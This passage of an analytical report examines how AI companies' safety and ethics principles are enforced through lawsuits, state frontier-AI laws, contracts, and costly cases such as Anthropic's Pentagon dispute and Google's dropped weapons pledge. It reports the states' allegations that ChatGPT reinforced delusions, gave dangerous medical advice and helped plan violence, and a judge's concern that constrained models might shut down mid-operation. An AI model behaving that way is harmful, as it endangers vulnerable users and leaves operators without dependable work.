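All three cases concerned what a product could do or what customers would earn from it, and none depended on an AI charter. Applying the same law to general statements about safety is newer, and the outcome is uncertain.

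### The 2026 suits and inquiries

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, accusing them of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The complaint quotes OpenAI's website, which describes safety as "core to our mission", and LinkedIn advertisements that promised parents "always-on teen safety protections" (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*). The advertisements are the stronger evidence, because Florida can try to show that the protections were sometimes off. The mission statement is closer to a principle, and Florida will probably have to rely on the overall impression it creates alongside the more specific claims.

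Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and then abused it by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping to plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that they want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect.

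| Action | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FTC and Workado | August 2025 | Final order, by consent |
| FTC and three marketing companies | May 2026 | Settlement, with orders proposed |
| Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman | June 2026 | Allegations |
| State attorneys general's investigation of OpenAI | June 2026 | Inquiry |
| Eight states' suits against OpenAI | October 2026 | Allegations |
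| FTC demands to Anthropic and OpenAI | October 2026 | Inquiry |

A coalition of state attorneys general had already asked OpenAI for information on a wide range of topics, and the company said it was co-operating, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). The federal inquiry is the most closely related to safety promises. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* describes it as a consumer protection matter. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). An inquiry does not establish whether either company misled anyone.

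OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter safeguards and parental controls, in August 2026, after Florida's suit and before the other eight suits. The timing fits the idea that legal pressure changed the product, but OpenAI also faced many private suits and growing public concern, and it may have planned the launch long before June. The internal documents that the states obtain may eventually show which of these mattered.

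### Laws that require a framework

Companies can avoid deception cases by publishing nothing, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that remove that option for the largest developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the other two laws take effect at the start of 2027.

SB 53 requires these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and makes it a violation of the law to depart from it. The state therefore enforces a text that the company wrote. According to the National Law Review, a company also faces a penalty if it makes materially false statements about its compliance or fails to report a serious safety incident. Companies have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.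 The penalty can reach $1 million per violation.

Only the attorney general can sue, so a member of the public who thinks a company has ignored its framework can complain but can't go to court. Staff may have a better chance of being heard, because the California Legislature's text requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for employees who believe that the company has broken the law or poses a catastrophic danger. This protects the sort of person who, in interviews about AI ethics work, expected to become an unprotected whistleblower. It wouldn't help an engineer who thought a loan model was biased, because the law is about catastrophic risk.

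The bill became milder on its way through the legislature. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added an exception for false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Companies no longer have to publish risk assessments for models they use only internally, and instead send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services.

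New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers, compared with the GDPR's ceiling of 4%. A fine of that size is unlikely to decide whether a company launches a model, though the publicity of a lawsuit over its own safety framework might.

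Illinois's SB 315 is similar to the other two laws, but it is the first to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Without an audit, a state has to learn about a breach from an incident report, a whistleblower or the news, and a company that skips a test may cause no incident. The value of the audits will depend on who chooses the auditor and who reads the findings.

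New York and Illinois have not yet had a chance to enforce their laws. California has, but outsiders will find it hard to judge how well its law works. According to McGuireWoods (2025), the state will publish information on incidents once a year from 2027, in anonymised, aggregated form, so readers may learn how many incidents companies reported but not which companies reported them.

It is also hard to know what SB 53 changed at the companies. Most of the published frameworks that METR counted had appeared by February 2025, before California passed the law, so having a framework is weak evidence that the law had an effect. Changes to those frameworks are more informative. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so researchers can now see when a company weakens a promise and the reasons it gives.

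### Principles as a condition of sale

A contract can make a principle enforceable without a regulator. Instead of relying on a supplier's assurances, a bank could require the supplier to guarantee a minimum approval ratio of 0.80 on the bank's own loan applicants, let the bank rerun the test, and let it end the contract without a fee if the model fails. In the United States, the FTC also considers it potentially deceptive for a company to fail to provide services it promised by contract.

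Contracts have two limits. An applicant the model wrongly rejects is not a party to the agreement, and the bank may prefer a discount to a correction. A small bank also has little bargaining power over a dominant cloud supplier.

Governments buy enough software to make vendors accept principles as contract terms. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that set truth-seeking and ideological neutrality as principles for the large language models that agencies buy. It directed agencies to put both into new contracts. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor did not fix a violation within a reasonable time, the vendor pays to remove the system.

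This gives a broad principle a direct financial consequence. But "ideologically neutral" is at least as hard to test as "fair", and people who agree that a model should be neutral may disagree about nearly every example. The order also lets vendors meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgements by disclosing documents such as their evaluations or instructions to the model. A vendor could comply by improving its documentation without changing the model. Outsiders can rarely see the contracts or the tests, so they can't easily tell which vendors have done more than that. The seven practices for high-impact systems give agencies something more concrete to write into a contract, such as access to test results.

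### Does liability make companies promise less?

Deception law, SB 53 and contracts can all make a company liable for its own statements. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to promise as little as possible, or to make promises that nobody can test.

The law does, to some extent, reward companies that promise little, because an express claim is easier to attack than a vague aim. If Holland & Knight (2026) is right that the FTC now does less about what AI products do and concentrates on false claims about them, a company that ships a careless product without making claims about it has less to fear from the agency than one that ships the same product with a detailed safety page. One recruitment company had promised to delete candidates' profiles, which made it easy for the ICO to criticise the company for keeping them.

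A company that nearly always keeps its promises still faces legal risk. Suppose it promises to test every release for bias, makes 50 releases a year and has a 1% chance of missing the test each time. The chance of at least one miss in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. A lawyer who knows this will want to replace the promise with "we are committed to testing", and the public will lose a promise that the company would have kept for 99% of releases.

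Saying less does not always reduce a company's legal risk. Article 5 of the GDPR applies whatever a company publishes, so the recruitment firm would have had to justify keeping the profiles even if it had promised nothing. The American state laws require large developers to publish a framework, and SB 53's good-faith exception protects a company that made an honest mistake about its own compliance. Omissions can also count as deception. Under the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (July 2026), a company that steers its model's answers contrary to what consumers reasonably expect may be deceiving them, but can avert this by being truthful about the model's aims. The policy would give companies a legal reason to say more.

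Companies also have commercial reasons to publish principles. Ahmed and Jia's research suggests that some do so to attract scarce researchers, a motive that competes with lawyers' caution. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to the dated steps of the Joint Commitment while the FTC was investigating both, so the inquiry evidently did not deter them from being specific. It may even have encouraged them, since a company under investigation has reason to look co-operative, though the White House was also pressing them.

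Customers are better off without claims that a company cannot support, such as those the FTC wanted Workado to stop making. Withdrawing a promise does harm when the company was keeping it. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher could take safety pages archived before Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, both from OpenAI and from developers that no state has sued, and count the sentences that name an action, a date or a number. Repeating the count a year later would show whether the language had become vaguer, and the researcher could then check whether each company had been keeping the promises it deleted.

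A company that wants to stay specific can also change what it promises. The company with 50 releases could promise to test every release and to publicly report any it missed, with the reason. It would then break its promise only if it failed to disclose a missed test.

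## What happens when keeping a principle is costly

A company can easily keep a promise to test every release until a test threatens to delay a launch. Its response then is the best evidence of whether the promise affects its conduct. If an organisation has never lost a sale, accepted a delay or given up a contract to keep a principle, outsiders can't tell whether it would have acted the same way without that principle.

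Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the companies with a transparency principle are committed to it. When the principle costs nothing, 95% of both the committed and the uncommitted companies keep it, so seeing a company keep it tells an observer nothing. When keeping it means losing a large contract, 80% of the committed companies keep it and 10% of the others do. If an observer sees a company give up the contract, the chance that the company is committed rises from 50% to

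(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 89%

One costly refusal is therefore better evidence than years of cheap compliance, though only about the principle at stake.

### Judging a costly case

Four questions help to establish whether a principles document had anything to do with the outcome:

- **What did the organisation refuse?** A contract of known value is better evidence than a project it hardly wanted.
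- **Who decided?** A committee that applied the text links the refusal to the document more closely than a chief executive responding to a protest.
- **Did the text change before or after the decision?** A principle written after a refusal can't have caused it, and one loosened just before a deal may have been loosened for the deal.
- **Did the organisation announce the change?** An organisation that explains a revision lets people dispute its reasons.

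### Google's pledge on weapons

Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the American privacy group EPIC, says that Google did not renew the contract and developed its AI principles in response to the outcry. Google told staff in early June 2018 that it would not renew the contract, days before it published the principles, so the principles did not cause that decision, and the protest probably led to both.

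According to Data Center Dynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons*, Google's principles ruled out applications including weapons, other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms.

In October 2018, soon after adopting its principles, Google withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles, but also that it lacked certifications for parts of the contract, so the principles may not have been decisive. In 2020 its cloud reviewers turned down the credit-scoring project.

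In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. Some employees objected that the military could use the services, and Google dismissed dozens of staff after protests in 2024. Google could argue that it had kept its 2018 pledge because general computing services are not designed mainly to injure people. Protesters could cite the same pledge by pointing to how a customer might use them.

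Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) established this from screenshots of the old page. Zeff's *Google removes pledge to not use AI for weapons from website* reported that the list had still been there the week before. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a Google spokesperson pointed to the blog post announcing the new principles, which did not mention the old promises (Fortune, 2025).

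The post was by Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president. They argued that the principles needed updating and that democracies should lead in developing AI. Fortune's *Google's AI views evolve in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape* (2025) reports that they also described a global competition for leadership in AI. The argument is serious because, if other states build military AI anyway, Google's refusal may weaken democratic governments without preventing any weapons. But it could also have justified a narrower pledge, such as refusing weapons work for governments that are not democracies. The replacement wording, quoted in The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025), promises "appropriate human oversight" and alignment with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.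 A reporter could have shown that Google was breaking the old pledge by building a weapon, but would find it much harder to show that its oversight was not "appropriate".

In 2026 Google also moved its AI responsibility team, about 90 people, out of DeepMind and into its global affairs division. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports fears that the team would lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats. The move did not change Google's principles, so comparing versions of them would not reveal it.

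### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These bans were much more specific than most AI principles. They were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used its model, Claude, or stop a particular use.

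In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 January 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" terms into the Pentagon's AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to agree |
| 26 February | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refuses |
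| 27 February | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth bars military contractors from doing business with it |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| 26 March | A federal judge in California temporarily blocks the measures |
| 27 August | The judge rules against the government |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds a parallel designation under another law |
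| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The dispute was therefore mostly about who could rule those uses out.

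The Pentagon had reason to worry about how exceptions to the restrictions would work. Emil Michael, its chief negotiator, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time if they needed one, which could be unworkable in a military operation. But a customer that objects to a supplier's terms can buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. Hegseth threatened either to designate Anthropic a risk to national security or to treat it as essential to national security by using the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

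The refusal was expensive for Anthropic, which had an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million over two years. It told the California court that if the measures stood in full, it would lose 50–100% of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. These are its own estimates, and a company suing over its losses has a reason to estimate high. But even $200 million is much more than most AI principles are known to have cost.

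Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the decision himself. The two bans had been in Anthropic's terms for about two years, and they probably made refusing easier because the Pentagon had to ask Anthropic to change an existing agreement. But Amodei had long campaigned for AI safety and might have refused without a written ban, so the text may not have caused the refusal.

### What the courts decided

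The two courts disagree about why the government punished Anthropic. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that Hegseth and Trump had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising the government in public. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the law Hegseth had used, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. Lin noted that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while the two bans were in force, and was still negotiating with it after the designation. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) called the ruling a major legal victory for the company.

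The appeals court considered a broader law from 2018, under which Hegseth had also designated Anthropic a risk. It held by two votes to one that this law covers a company that limits what its product does, whatever the company's motives. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not because it supported AI regulation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He also worried that overly constrained models might shut down during a military operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

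Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had not meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and becoming a national security risk.

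The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). On 20 November, the full appeals court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case, but *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), published that day, predicted that it probably would.

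Whichever court is right, winning would not get Anthropic its contract back. Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, so the courts can at most limit further punishment.

### The promise Anthropic loosened

In February 2026, while it was refusing the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it had first published in 2023. In earlier versions, Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place for a more dangerous model. The new version made that promise conditional. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful competitors carried on, the world might not be any safer.

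This is similar to Google's argument about weapons, and critics can object that both companies could have predicted competition when they made their promises. But Anthropic published its reasons with the new policy, while Google's post did not mention the pledge it had dropped.

A pause would probably have hurt Anthropic more than losing its defence business, because a developer that stops training for long can lose its place at the frontier. Anthropic kept the two bans even though it lost a customer, but it loosened its promise to pause. Its refusal to the Pentagon is therefore good evidence of how it treats the two bans, but poor evidence of how it would treat its other commitments.

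### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains one of the most demanding promises any AI company has made. If another project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start helping it. The Charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. But OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is, so outsiders would struggle to show that it had broken the promise, even if a competitor were plainly ahead.

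The Charter also commits OpenAI to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. People could disagree about whether military AI concentrates power or, by arming a democracy, prevents a worse concentration. The Charter can't settle that disagreement, whereas Anthropic had banned two named uses and so had to refuse the Pentagon or change its terms.

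In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) studied how OpenAI's language has changed since its founding. They collected 424 articles it published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025, counted key terms by year and read the articles that mentioned ethics. Only 16 articles (3.8%) used "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it just once. One of the articles with the most mentions announced a new chief compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber included "ethics".

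| Term on OpenAI's website | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Alignment | 5 | 57 | 40 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 386 |
| Safe or safety | 121 | 64 | 687 |

Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety and alignment, which favours technical staff and sidelines questions of justice. Safety does dominate the word counts, but they are weak evidence of a retreat from ethics, because OpenAI had rarely used the word before. At the 2019 ratio of ethics to safety mentions, OpenAI would have mentioned ethics about 11 times in 2024 instead of seven. The raw totals also rise when a company publishes more, as OpenAI probably did after it launched ChatGPT.

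OpenAI also seems to adopt academics' vocabulary when it writes with or for them. About 17% of its research publications used an ethics word, more than four times the share among its web articles, and two of the three publications that used such words most had outside co-authors.

Wilfley and colleagues call the pattern ethics-washing, which usually means talking about ethics to cover for a lack of action. This is an odd charge against a company that rarely mentions ethics, unless the company now uses talk of safety in the same way. Word counts can't show whether it does, and the researchers call for work comparing such statements with technical practice. A better test of the Charter would be to look for decisions in which OpenAI's staff or directors relied on it to delay a model or turn down a deal.

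### Does revision prove that principles don't bind?

One view is that these cases show principles to be worthless. Google kept its pledge on weapons for more than six years, then deleted it after the market and the politics changed. Nobody could stop it, and the pledge is still missing from its principles. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause before it had to make a costly pause. A commitment that a company can rewrite whenever it likes doesn't bind it the way a law or contract does.

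Defenders reply that a written pledge at least makes a retreat noticeable. Reporters compared Google's old and new pages within a day or so, campaigners could quote the deleted sentences, and the company had to give some reason for the change. A company that never wrote a pledge can take the same military contract without anyone calling it a reversal. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and those suppliers had no broken promise to explain. Counting revisions therefore makes companies with specific pledges look worse than companies with vague ones.

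People could also cite the written limits in the Anthropic case. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their competitor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin used the history of the two bans as evidence that the government's alarm was not genuine, but the appeals court treated the same bans as a reason to uphold the designation. Customers did not clearly reward the refusal. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of being associated with it.

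The defenders are right that publishing principles makes it visible when a company abandons them, but that is a modest benefit unless somebody can act on it. Reporting on Google's deletion of its pledge did not bring the pledge back. The pledge may still have had an effect while it lasted. Google cited its principles when it gave up the chance to win the JEDI contract, and it might have bid if the principles had never existed.

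### Decisions that nobody records

The public cases are a poor sample of costly decisions. Outsiders can read the emails between Amodei and Michael because Anthropic sued, but most companies that turn down a customer never explain the decision in court. Sales staff may drop a doubtful deal before any reviewer sees it, so even the company may have no record that a principle affected the outcome.

Quiet concessions are just as easy to miss. A company may publicise the one condition it refused to give up and say little about the ten it dropped in the same negotiation. Because dramatic refusals get more publicity, counting them would not show how often principles prevail.

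If Lin is right that Anthropic suffered mainly because it criticised the government in public, companies have even more reason to refuse quietly. The appeals court's explanation discourages them from refusing at all, at least when the customer is the Pentagon.

An organisation could fill some of the gap by keeping a confidential log. For each disputed deal or launch, a bank could record which principle was at stake, who decided, what the decision was likely to cost and whether the principle prevailed. Staff would be tempted to leave out the cases where it didn't, so an auditor should draw a sample from the sales team's list of deals, won and lost, and check how many of the disputed ones appear in the log.
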